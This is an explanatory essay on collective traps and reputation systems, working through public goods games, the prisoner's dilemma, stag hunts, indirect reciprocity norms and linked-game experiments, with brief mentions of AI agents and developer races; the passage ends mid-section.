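# Reputation systems as a way out of collective traps, from human groups and markets to AI agents and AI developers

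## Collective traps and what a reputation can change

A collective trap is a situation in which each party makes the best choice for itself, but all of them like the outcome less than one they could have reached together. Fishing fleets that empty a sea they all depend on are in such a trap, and so are countries in an arms race. One possible way out is a reputation system, in which people keep a record of what each party has done, judge it, and treat the party better or worse as a result. Researchers in economics, biology and philosophy study both collective traps and reputation systems with small games, and one of the simplest contains most of the difficulty.

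Four players each hold 10 tokens and decide privately whether to put them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, including anyone who contributed nothing. If all four contribute, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player ends with 16, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. If three contribute and one does not, the pot grows from 30 to 48 and each player receives 12, but the free rider also keeps his own 10 and ends with 22.

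This is a public goods game, and researchers run it with real money. For *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, 182 male volunteers from a German university played it at twice these stakes. The trap is that each token put in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. He loses 0.6 whatever the others do, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. *Action Being Character* explains that the same conflict arises whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. Below that range, contributions lose value, and above it, a contributor gets back more than he puts in. With the same multiplier, a contributor loses more in a larger group. Among forty players, he gets back only 0.04 of each token.

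If one of the four players free rides, the contributors each end with 12, still more than the 10 they would have had if nobody had contributed. With two free riders, the remaining contributors each end with 8. But people do not always follow the incentive to free ride. In experiments that let players contribute any fraction of their tokens, average contributions are usually between 40 and 60 percent, according to *Action Being Character*.

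### No reason to cooperate, or no confidence in the others

With only two players, the public goods game becomes the prisoner's dilemma. With the same tokens and multiplier, two contributors get 16 each, two keepers get 10 each, and a lone contributor gets 8 while the other player gets 18. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the story behind the name. Two robbers sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers to free either one if he confesses and his partner stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint silence to joint confession. In general, the game needs four payoffs in the order T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation of cheating a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment of mutual defection, and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. Mutual defection, unlike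 mutual cooperation, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone.

The stag hunt looks similar but works differently. The philosopher Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, takes it from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hare is worth 3, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting the stag alone brings nothing. Each hunter does best by matching his partner's choice, so both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. A hunter who thinks his partner will hunt the stag with probability p expects 4p from the stag and 3 from a hare, so he hunts the stag only if p is above three quarters. At even odds he hunts hares, although a successful stag hunt would bring him more.

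So people can fail to cooperate because they lack a reason to, or because they lack confidence that others will, and solving one problem may not solve the other. A player in the public goods game who is told that the other three are certain to contribute still does better by free riding, which brings him 22, than by contributing, which brings him 16. But if a stag hunter is told the same about his partner and believes it, the problem is solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some writers call games like the stag hunt "assurance" games for this reason.

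Assurance gets harder as the group grows. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, and Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt in which the problem of trust multiplies. Suppose the payoffs stay at 4, 3 and 0, and the hunt needs ten companions, each of whom decides independently. Hunting stag then has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all ten show up exceeds three quarters, which requires each to be about 97 percent reliable. Yet in a series of experiments that Skyrms reports, most players began with the risky, cooperative move. When the players then met again in random pairs, whole groups drifted to all stag or all hare, depending on how they had started.

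### Moloch, multipolar traps and Darwinian traps

Writers outside game theory have other names for these situations. A "multipolar trap" is a collective trap among many independent actors, none of whom can impose an agreement on the rest. "Moloch", a name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, personifies the competition. One competitor gives up something everyone values to get ahead, and the others must do the same or lose. In the end their relative positions are unchanged, and they have all lost what they gave up.

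Kristian Rönn, a Swedish entrepreneur who once worked on catastrophic risks at the University of Oxford, wrote a book about the "Darwinian trap". His *Darwinian traps and existential risks*, which summarises the book's opening argument, defines "Darwinian demons" as selection pressures that drive short-sighted behaviour with widespread harmful results. It lists multipolar traps, Moloch and the tragedy of the commons as other terms for the same phenomenon. His examples range from the collapse of the Grand Banks cod fishery to the race between AI developers. In The Jim Rutt Show's interview *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, he said he had wanted a name that stressed the evolutionary origin, but would now probably use "Moloch" because he saw no use in adding more terms.

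The evolutionary name also implies that those who behave badly prosper and multiply until nobody else is left. This is true of the one-off prisoner's dilemma but only partly true of the stag hunt. With the payoffs above, as Skyrms shows, hare hunters take over a population in which fewer than 75 percent hunt stag, but above that share stag hunters spread and selection protects cooperation. Someone who describes an industry as caught by Moloch has therefore not yet specified which game it is playing, or whether its members need a penalty or a credible assurance.

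### What another round changes

Cooperation depends heavily on whether the players expect to meet again. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. The chance that another round happens has the same effect. The mathematician John Nash made this point in comments on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, which two of his colleagues ran in 1950. A δ of 0.6 can therefore describe a patient player who may never meet the other again or an impatient one who certainly will.

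Skyrms works through a case with δ at 0.6 and two strategies. A player using the first, which Skyrms calls Trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. A player using the second always defects, like the "Foole" whom Thomas Hobbes set out to refute. Two Trigger players each get 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 in all. A Foole who meets a Trigger player gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4.5 in all.

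| What the player and the partner do | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Same game repeated, δ = 0.6 | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

Cheating a cooperator now yields less than cooperating, 4.5 against 5. The break-even point for this pair of strategies is δ = (T − R)/(T − P), here one half. Defecting against a defector still yields more than cooperating, 2.5 against 1.5, so the repeated game is a stag hunt. Repetition gives each player a reason to cooperate, but only if they are confident enough that the other will too. Skyrms also concludes that the prospect of future rounds converts one problem of cooperation into another.

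The second problem does shrink as the future gets longer. At δ = 0.6, a player should choose Trigger only if he thinks the chance that his partner is also a Trigger player is above two thirds. At δ = 0.9, the threshold falls to one ninth, because the loss from trying cooperation once with the wrong partner is small compared with the gain from a good partnership.

Trigger is a severe form of direct reciprocity, the practice of helping those who have helped you. It needs the same two parties to meet repeatedly. In a city or a large market they usually don't, and a cheat can move on to the next stranger. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that direct reciprocity relies on one individual's memory of another, while indirect reciprocity relies on a group's shared memory.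 Hobbes had this wider version in mind when he warned the Foole that a man who breaks his covenants will find no society willing to take him in, so that others will refuse him as well as the man he cheated.

A trader who sells to each customer only once has a δ of nearly zero with any one of them. If customers talk to each other, the relevant δ is the chance that he will want to sell to anyone again, which may be close to 1. Reputation can thus give people who will never meet again a reason to deal honestly. A wary stag hunter can also use it to learn which partners have turned up before, which may make him more confident in them.

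### Who pays for the punishment

Somebody has to act on what the record shows. Contributors who discover a free rider can stop contributing themselves, but then they also lose the benefits of cooperation, a loss that *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes as steep. They can punish him instead. In the four-player game, free riding gains him 6 tokens, so a fine of more than 6 would remove the temptation if he were sure to receive it. If one of the three contributors spends 2 tokens to impose the fine, he ends the round with 10, while the two who left the punishment to him end with 12.

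Those two are second-order free riders: they behave well themselves but leave others the burden of punishing those who do not. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that punishment is a public good too, and people can fail to provide it for the same reason that they fail to fill the pot. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do and gradually replace them. Once few punishers remain, free riders can exploit the group again.

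When a cheat has a bad reputation, the others can leave him out, which is cheaper than paying to punish him. If the three contributors play the next round without him, their pot grows from 30 to 48 tokens and each still gets 16, while he keeps his 10 and earns nothing on them. Excluding him costs the contributors nothing in this case. But where the cheat is also the cheapest supplier or the richest customer, shunning him means giving up a profitable deal, and each party will again prefer that the others do it.

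### The four parts of a reputation system

Any reputation system needs a record, a judgement, a consequence, and a future that the judged party cares about. Take a fishery in which every boat has agreed to a quota. The record might be a harbour log of each boat's catch. If boats can land fish elsewhere at night, the log will miss much of the catch, and even an honestly kept log will miss some cheating. The four-player game illustrates the effect of these gaps. Exclusion takes 6 tokens from a cheat in every later round, the difference between 16 and 10. If the others always catch him, an average of one further round (δ = 1/2) is enough to cancel his gain. If they catch him only half the time, it takes an average of two further rounds (δ = 2/3).

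The log records that a boat exceeded its quota, but not whether its crew did wrong. They may have bought a neighbour's allowance, or the scales may have been faulty. Someone must decide what counts as good conduct, and the others must then decide how to treat a boat with a bad reputation. Buyers may refuse its fish, or the harbour may refuse it a berth. Theorists treat these decisions separately. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* distinguishes an assessment rule, which assigns a good or bad reputation based on an observed action, from an action rule, which specifies how people should behave towards someone with that reputation. A community can have a strict assessment rule but a weak action rule, so that everyone knows who the cheats are and still buys from them.

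The last part is the easiest to overlook because it depends on the party being judged, not on the people who run the system. A skipper has little to lose from a bad reputation if he plans to sell his boat in a few months or expects to go bankrupt unless he overfishes now. In either case his δ is low, and a better log will not raise it.

### Reputation as a market

A "market in reputation" can mean any of three things. One is competition for partners. When people can choose whom to deal with, those with good records attract better partners, and those with bad records are left with each other or with no one. This mechanism, called partner choice, works without anyone setting out to punish.

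Reputation can also be worth money. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, people who know that others are judging them treat their good name like a "valuable commodity". In trade, a seller whom buyers trust can charge more than an unknown one, and would lose this reputational premium by cheating.

Finally, people can bet on what a party will do next. Forecasters might stake money on whether a company will cause a serious accident within the year, and those who predict well profit. Rönn wants to combine such forecasts into a score for each organisation, in what he calls a reputational market. An organisation need not trade in the market to have a score, and its score can fall before it has done anything wrong.

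## How a shared record makes cooperation pay among strangers

Researchers use the donation game to work out when a good reputation is worth its cost. A donor decides whether to give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to himself. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. In a single meeting the donor does best by refusing, although every gift raises the group's total payoff by b − c.

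Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, set up a version in which a recipient can never return the favour. Their aim was to study AI agents built on language models, but the mathematics applies to any self-interested player. In each round the players meet in random pairs, no pair meets twice, and whoever was the donor in one round is the recipient in the next. Suppose everyone can see who gave and who refused, and donors permanently exclude anyone who has refused a recipient in good standing. A donor who gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth

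−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor who refuses saves c, but nobody gives to him again, so he has no reason to give again and his total is 0. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when δ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is one third. A donor who gives can expect to gain 1.25 at δ = 0.6 and almost 9 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.3 he can expect to lose 0.11, so he refuses. Permanent exclusion increases the loss from cheating, but it does not make less patient people cooperate, because a milder penalty would give the same threshold. If a donor who refused missed only the next gift, he would lose δb and save c, so he would still give whenever δb ≥ c.

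### Gaps in the record and a known last round

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, found that cooperation requires q > c/b, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. They compared this with Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that natural selection favours helping a relative only if relatedness exceeds c/b.

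A short calculation gives the same result for the alternating game. Suppose a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q and gives unless he knows it is bad. A player who always refuses then still collects b with probability 1 − q each time he is a recipient, which is worth δ(1 − q)b/(1 − δ²). Giving is worth more than this when δqb > c. For very patient players the condition becomes q > c/b, or q > 1/3 with the numbers above. At δ = 0.6, donors must know the record more than five times in nine. Less patience and less knowledge of records have the same effect, because each reduces the expected reward for giving.

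If nobody outside the pair ever learns what the donor did, q is zero and he refuses. Donors also refuse in every round if they all know which round will be last, even when everyone can see a perfect record. In the last round a donor has no future to protect, so he refuses everybody. A good reputation is then worthless in the round before, so donors refuse in that round too, and the same reasoning holds for every earlier round. This argument doesn't apply if there is always a good enough chance of another round.

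Zhu and colleagues also replace the full public record with gossip. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and he then announces it to everyone. If recipients tell the truth, the condition is again δ ≥ c/b. A recipient's report does not affect how donors treat him, so he gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. The result therefore depends on people being honest when it makes no difference to them.

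### Kandori's two results

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, the economist Kandori (1992) proved that cooperation can survive in a community whose members keep changing partners, even if each member knows only his own experience. He also proved that such a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if its members carry a label, such as a reputation or a licence, which the community updates systematically.

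Strangers can sometimes cooperate without any record, despite the argument about q. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this literature, explains how this works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random, anonymous partners. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads until it reaches the player who started it, so a patient player cooperates to avoid setting it off. This deterrent cannot work in Zhu and colleagues' game, because no pair meets twice in an endless series of rounds. That requires an endless supply of strangers, among whom the defection has no realistic chance of spreading back to its source.

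In a finite community, the time the infection takes to spread grows with the logarithm of the population. Wolitzky estimates that personal experience is no longer enough to sustain cooperation once the population exceeds about e^(1/(1 − δ)). That is roughly 22,000 people at δ = 0.9 and a dozen at δ = 0.6.

A few people who always defect harm cooperation more than a large population does on its own. Wolitzky describes a theorem he proved with Takuo Sugaya about populations in which each member has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always defects. If such a population is large and anonymous, its members end up little better off than if everyone defected, however patient they are. When one more person decides to cheat, nobody can tell this apart from chance variation in the number of people who always defect, so nobody can make punishment depend on it.

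Recognising faces does not solve the problem if any two people rarely meet. Each player sees one other person's action per round, so keeping track of everyone takes a number of rounds proportional to the population, and punishment comes too late to deter anyone. Gossip solves the problem because a partner can pass on his opinion of everybody else in a single conversation. Large communities therefore need something like the labels in Kandori's other result, and somebody has to decide how to update them.

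### Image scoring and the cost of punishing

Nowak and Sigmund used the simplest label, a number called an image score, which starts at 0, rises by one when a player gives and falls by one when he refuses. Each player gives only to recipients whose score reaches his threshold. One simulation began with 100 players whose thresholds were random. In each generation the players formed 125 random pairs, and a gift added b = 1 to the recipient's winnings and took c = 0.1 from the giver's. Players left offspring in proportion to their winnings. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of 0, so they all gave to newcomers and refused anyone who had refused more often than he had given.

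Cooperation could win even when players had only about two interactions in a lifetime. A defector then has only a one in four chance of facing punishment, because he must be a donor first and a recipient afterwards. But when Nowak and Sigmund gave a few offspring random thresholds, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. Players who gave to everyone slowly spread among those who discriminated. Defectors then returned to exploit these givers, until strict discriminators drove the defectors out again.

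Image scoring doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, so a donor who refuses a known cheat loses a point, just as if he had refused an honest person. For example, a donor with a clean record might meet a cheat when c = 1, b = 3 and δ = 0.6. If one refusal means exclusion, giving to the cheat preserves a future worth 1.25 in total, while refusing leaves the donor with nothing. So the donor gives, and the cheat escapes punishment. Zhu and colleagues' gossip strategy has the same flaw, because donors refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported, but recipients report every refusal, including justified ones.

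Graded scores do not remove the flaw. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that a donor's future does not depend on his partner's score, so he has no reason to treat good and bad partners differently. He gives up c when he gives to either. He does best to give to everyone if the improvement in his own score is worth more than c, and to no one if it is worth less. He is willing to discriminate only if the improvement is worth exactly c.

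Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, describe how cooperation collapses after someone who means to give accidentally fails to do so. He gets a bad reputation, so the next donor refuses him. That donor then gets a bad reputation too, and a third person refuses him.

### Standing, stern judging and the leading eight

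A community can avoid this if its members also consider whom the donor refused. Under simple standing, a donor becomes bad only by refusing a good recipient, and whatever he does to a bad recipient counts as good. Stern judging is stricter because a donor also becomes bad if he helps a bad recipient. It differs from image scoring in exactly the cases where the recipient is bad.

| What the donor does | Donor's reputation under image scoring | Donor's reputation under stern judging |
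|---|---|---|
| Gives to a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad |
| Gives to a bad recipient | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good |

Under either standing or stern judging, a donor who refuses a cheat saves c and keeps his good reputation, so he now has a reason to refuse. But observers must know more. To judge the refusal, they need the recipient's reputation, which depends on how he treated someone else, whose reputation mattered in turn. Clark and colleagues doubt that many societies have this depth of information. Wolitzky shows that a community can manage with less, knowing only what a person and his partner did to each other in each past meeting. The person is then good if every meeting ended either in mutual cooperation or in one side punishing the other as prescribed.

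Rules can also take the donor's own earlier reputation into account. With two actions, two possible reputations for the donor and two for the recipient, there are eight cases to judge and therefore 256 possible assessment rules. Each of these can go with any of 16 action rules. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight combinations, now called the "leading eight", that produce almost full cooperation when mistakes are rare, and under which anyone who acts differently does worse. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, summarise what the eight have in common:

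- Good people help good people and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad.
- A good person who meets a bad one refuses him and stays good.
- A bad person who helps a good one becomes good again.

Three cases remain open: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each can be judged good or bad, which gives the eight rules. They include standing and stern judging, but not image scoring, because it breaks the third principle.

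When mistakes are very rare, the leading eight are stable for any b greater than c. This fits the condition δ ≥ c/b, because the theory assumes so many rounds that δ is practically 1. Murase and Hilbe found another sixteen stable rules. Across all of them, rules that quickly restore the reputations of people who have suffered from a mistake need a larger benefit to be stable, probably because deliberate cheats can recover their reputations just as quickly.

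### When observers disagree

The success of the leading eight depends on the assumption that everyone holds the same opinion of each person. Suppose instead that each observer judges independently. Anna thinks Carl is good, but Ben has misread something Carl did and thinks Carl is bad. When Anna helps Carl, Ben applies stern judging and decides that she is bad too, because she helped someone he considers bad. Later he refuses to help her, and everyone who still thinks well of Anna concludes that Ben is bad, so his one mistake has led people to disagree about all three of them.

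*Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) gives equations for where reputations settle under several rules, with shared and with private judgement. In the example below, everyone means to help the good and refuse the bad, people who mean to give fail to do so 1 percent of the time, and observers reach the wrong verdict 1 percent of the time. The equations then give the following shares of people with a good reputation, as seen by a typical observer.

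| Assessment rule | Everyone shares one judgement | Each observer judges privately |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | 34% |
| Simple standing | 98% | 88% |
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% |

The 34 percent for image scoring is the collapse that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki describe, and making mistakes rarer barely helps. Donors give to good recipients and refuse bad ones, so without mistakes each donor ends up with the same reputation as his recipient, and the overall share of good reputations doesn't change. A donor who meets a good recipient can end up with a bad reputation by failing to give or by being misjudged, while one who refuses a bad recipient can end up with a good reputation only by being misjudged. If the two error rates are equal and very small, the share of good reputations therefore settles at one third.

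In the same equations, 50 percent of observers under stern judging also think well of someone who never helps, and 50 percent think well of someone who always helps. Reputation no longer depends on conduct, so a cheat loses nothing. Under standing, only about 13 percent of observers think well of someone who never helps. Standing holds up better because donors don't damage their own reputation by helping someone with a bad one. Disagreement can hurt them only when they refuse to help someone the observer considers good.

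Fujimoto and Ohtsuki report the same ranking from a separate analysis, in which standing can be stable under private judgement but stern judging is not. They cite simulations in which people who always helped and people who never helped could both spread, and none of the leading eight kept cooperation going. Agreement between observers therefore matters at least as much as the choice of rule.

### Repairing the agreement, or doing without it

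The most direct remedy is to make people agree, through rapid gossip or an institution that publishes one verdict on each person. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, studied how widely people have to agree. In their model, members of a group share all their opinions, but different groups may disagree. With a single group, this is the standard model of public reputation. As the number of groups grows, cooperation quickly becomes unstable, even when all groups use the same rule. Cooperation recovers somewhat if people deal mostly with members of their own group.

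Kessinger and colleagues also let people move to whichever group was doing better. Usually one group took over the population, and a group that used stern judging could do so even if it started as a minority. Stern judging therefore competes best when groups judge together, even though it fails most completely when individuals judge alone. A community with a trusted central register might do well with stern judging, while one that relies on personal impressions would be safer with standing.

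Other remedies accept that people will disagree and try to limit the harm. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki mention generosity, which means sometimes helping or forgiving people with a bad reputation. They also mention empathy, which means judging a donor by what the donor believed about the recipient, not by the observer's own opinion. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes a finer scale, on which observers give each person a numerical score and treat anyone above a threshold as good. One mistaken verdict then moves a score by a point, which usually leaves the person on the same side of the threshold, and later verdicts can correct it. Image scoring also has a fine scale but doesn't allow justified refusals, so the gain comes from combining the scale with a rule that does.

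Clark and colleagues go back to recording only what a person himself did, which doesn't require judging anyone else. Each person's record is the number of times he has defected, plus occasional errors. When two people meet, they cooperate if both counts are below a limit K. If K is too low, errors soon push honest people over it. If it is too high, people with clean records can cheat several times before others stop cooperating with them.

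This works only in some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, let g = (T − R)/(R − P) be the gain from cheating a cooperator and l = (P − S)/(R − P) the loss from cooperating with someone who cheats, both relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation. A clean record must be worth more than g, so that people don't cheat good partners, but less than l, so that they don't keep cooperating with bad partners to protect their own record. Clark and colleagues find that, allowing for errors and limited lifetimes, their strategy works when g < l/(1 + l). If g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, up to 71 percent of people can cooperate when lives are long and errors are rare.

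The donation game fails this test because the giver loses c whatever the partner does. If both players can give at once, with c = 1 and b = 3, then g and l are both 0.5, but g would have to be below one third to pass. Simple records are better suited to dangerous joint ventures. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, where an animal that attacks alone runs a far greater risk than one that attacks with others.

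Simple records can also support cooperation in more games if people are able to walk away. In the donation game, people punish a refusal to help by refusing to help in turn, so an observer who sees only the action cannot tell the punisher from the cheat. Wolitzky explains that this confusion disappears if people can decline to deal with a cheat. Turning away a known swindler is not fraud, so a list of each merchant's frauds is enough to tell punishers from cheats.

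A simple list of past defaults can fail to deter new ones if it shows when each default happened. Wolitzky describes a model of lending by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas in which lenders see a borrower's exact history for a fixed number of past periods. A borrower whose only default is about to drop off the list is already a good risk, so lenders lend to him early. This effectively makes the list one period shorter, and the same reasoning then applies again, until no default carries a penalty. Lenders can prevent this if the list shows only whether the borrower defaulted at some point during those periods, because they then cannot tell old defaults from recent ones.

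### Why universal refusal remains an equilibrium

Cooperation can last under these conditions, but they don't guarantee that it will begin. Suppose everyone keeps a perfect record, δ is close to 1, b is many times c, and everyone refuses everyone. A donor who gave would lose c and get nothing back, because the next donor would see the gift in the record and still refuse him. So he refuses too. Everyone else is in the same position, and nobody can gain by changing alone. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about gossip, and add that cooperation also collapses if all recipients send false reports.

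A record therefore makes cooperation possible without selecting it, and the donation game with a record is a kind of stag hunt. Suppose a share p of the population helps people in good standing, the rest never help anyone, and a donor can refuse the never-helpers without losing his good name. In each later pair of rounds he can expect to receive b with probability p and to pay c with probability p. Helping a good recipient today then pays if

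pδ(b − δc)/(1 − δ²) ≥ c.

With c = 1 and b = 3, he needs at least 44 percent of the others to use the record when δ is 0.6, and about 10 percent when δ is 0.9. When δ is 1/3, the lowest value at which cooperation can last, he needs all of them to use it.

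## Rewarding contributors to a group with help and with better partners

In the donation game, a donor can refuse to help a known cheat without hurting anyone else, but a player who stops contributing in a public goods game hurts everyone else in the group. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, the multiplier is 1.6, and one player free rides. If a contributor responds by keeping his own tokens, the free rider gets 4 tokens less, but so does each of the two players who did nothing wrong. The contributor himself gains 6 tokens, so the others cannot easily tell whether he is punishing a free rider or has become one. Withholding also punishes the free rider less in a larger group. Among forty players, the free rider loses only 0.4 of a token, and so does each of the 38 players who did nothing wrong.

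In *Punish or perish?*, Sigmund (2007) asks whom a player should reciprocate with if his group contains both a cooperator and a cheat. According to the biologist Gilbert Roberts, reciprocity works in pairs but breaks down in larger groups, because nobody can retaliate against one defector without further damaging cooperation.

### Stopping at the first bad reputation

Players can accept this damage and withdraw anyway. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied when that works. In their main model, random groups of three play a public goods game, and each player knows whether the others have good or bad reputations. An assessment rule has to cover twelve cases, because a player's own reputation may be good or bad, he may have two, one or no partners with good reputations, and he may contribute or refuse.

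With a multiplier of 2 and error rates of 2 percent, 656 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule kept cooperation stable. At a multiplier of 1.1, where the group gains little from contributions, only 128 did. All 128 follow a principle that Wei and colleagues summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Everyone should contribute when both partners are good, but a good player who meets exactly one bad partner should refuse, and keeps his good reputation when he does. This settles five of the twelve cases, and each of the other seven has two options, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. With two players, the principle reduces to what the leading eight have in common.

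Wei and colleagues find that under the rules that best resist free riders, members stop contributing at the first sign of a bad partner, even though good partners lose out too. If members kept contributing until all their partners were bad, a free rider could benefit from any group that still had one good member.

That loss is tolerable if groups are small and bad reputations are rare. If 5 percent of people have a bad reputation, a player's two partners are both good 90 percent of the time. In a group of forty, all 39 partners would be good only 14 percent of the time, so members who followed the principle would rarely contribute. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in groups of four, but a large community needs a way to punish free riders one at a time.

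Twelve of the 128 rules also have a tipping point, because they make it hard or impossible to regain a good reputation when few people still have one. If too many people start out with a bad reputation, almost everyone ends up with one and cooperation stops. The models with pairs have no such tipping point.

### Linking the group game to a second game

People who share a fishery or an irrigation canal usually also lend each other tools and help when someone is ill, and they can refuse this help to any one person. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, worked out how such help can support a group project.

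Their model has two stages. First, each member of a group of n people decides whether to contribute to a project, at a net cost C to himself. The benefit of his contribution goes to the others. Then the group plays a mutual aid game. In each period, one random member needs help, and each of the others can give him a benefit b at a cost c. Another period follows with probability δ, so there are 1/(1 − δ) periods on average.

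Panchanathan and Boyd call their main strategy Shunner. A Shunner contributes to the project and then helps anyone in good standing. Someone who didn't contribute is in bad standing for life and never gets a Shunner's help. Someone who contributed but then failed to help a person in good standing loses good standing, but can regain it by helping the next time.

A member in good standing gains (b − c)(n − 1)/n per period on average, because he is sometimes the one in need and otherwise one of the helpers. If nobody makes mistakes, contributing to the project therefore pays when

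[(n − 1)/n] × (b − c)/(1 − δ) > C.

In one of their examples n is 100, b is 2, c is 1, δ is 0.95 and C is 5. Mutual aid is then worth 19.8 to each member, almost four times the cost of contributing. It is still worth about 17.9 if people accidentally fail to help 5 percent of the time.

The threat of exclusion works only if members carry it out. In this model they want to, because refusing to help a free rider saves c and counts as justified, as it does under simple standing. Even when everyone contributes to the project, Shunners do better than indiscriminate helpers as long as someone occasionally fails to help by accident, which gives Shunners a reason to refuse help. With costly fines, the same accidents hurt punishers, who have to pay to impose another fine each time. Sigmund adds that if a group also fines members who don't punish, some will leave those fines to others and become a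 third order of free riders, and so on.

Each time someone punishes another member by refusing help, the group loses b − c. But the punisher doesn't have to give anything up, so nobody has a reason to leave the punishment to others.

### What linked games can enforce, and how they start

The condition above does not depend on the project's value to the group. A community can therefore use mutual aid to enforce anything that costs a member less than mutual aid is worth to him, even if that cost exceeds the benefit to everyone else. In the example, members would keep up a pointless ritual that cost each of them 15. Panchanathan and Boyd acknowledge that their mechanism can also stabilise harmful norms.

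The link is also hard to introduce. If people already help each other but ignore who contributes to the project, a newcomer who refuses to help non-contributors is refusing people whom everyone else considers good. The others judge him to be a cheat and stop helping him. The more mutual aid is worth, the more he loses. In Panchanathan and Boyd's calculations, a few Shunners can spread through a community with long-lasting mutual aid only if they meet other Shunners very often, for example if group members are as genetically similar as full siblings.

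Once enough people have adopted the link, it spreads without such help. Fewer than half need to adopt it first if the project is worth more than people put into it and the condition above holds. Panchanathan and Boyd expect competition between groups, or imitation of more successful groups, to favour groups that link the two games. A reformer who cannot wait for that has to persuade many people to change at once.

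They also assume that everyone sees the same record, and did not analyse what happens when observers disagree. Since disagreement does so much harm among pairs, it probably weakens linked games too.

### Experiments with linked games

In *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) had 114 first-year students, in 19 groups of six, play a game for real money under pseudonyms. The game linked two kinds of round. In a public goods round, each player could put 2.50 German marks into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared among all six. In a giving round, each could pay 2.50 marks to give another player 4 marks, after seeing that player's past decisions in both kinds of round. Recipients could not repay their own donors.

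Ten groups alternated between the two games for sixteen rounds. The other nine played eight public goods rounds and then eight giving rounds. In these nine groups, contributions to the pot fell steadily, as they usually do. In the alternating groups, contributions did not fall significantly and were much higher on average, so these groups earned more.

The payoffs help explain why. A contributor got back 0.83 marks of his 2.50, so he lost 1.67, while a gift was worth 4. Contributing therefore paid if it raised his chance of receiving a gift by 42 percentage points in one later round, or by 14 points in each of three. Players who had just refused to contribute were significantly more likely to be refused a gift in the next giving round. Milinski and colleagues point out that donors need no special desire to punish in order to refuse, since refusing lets them keep their money.

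The donors may only have been returning a benefit they had received from someone's contribution. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2005) tested this in *Reputation is valuable within and outside one's own social group* by moving some players to another group for the giving rounds, where the donors had gained nothing from the players' contributions. These players' reputations were still valuable there, as the title indicates.

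The outcome of the linked game also depends on what donors consider bad behaviour. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, describe an experiment that linked a public goods game to a set of prisoner's dilemmas. Linking the games led to high contributions in the United States but had no such effect among students in Romania, who had the same record to go by but did not punish free riders in the second game.

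### Reputation alongside fines

Bettina Rockenbach, an economist, and Manfred Milinski let students at the University of Erfurt decide whether fines are still necessary if withholding help is cheaper. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes the two experiments, in which groups of eight played 20 rounds of a public goods game.

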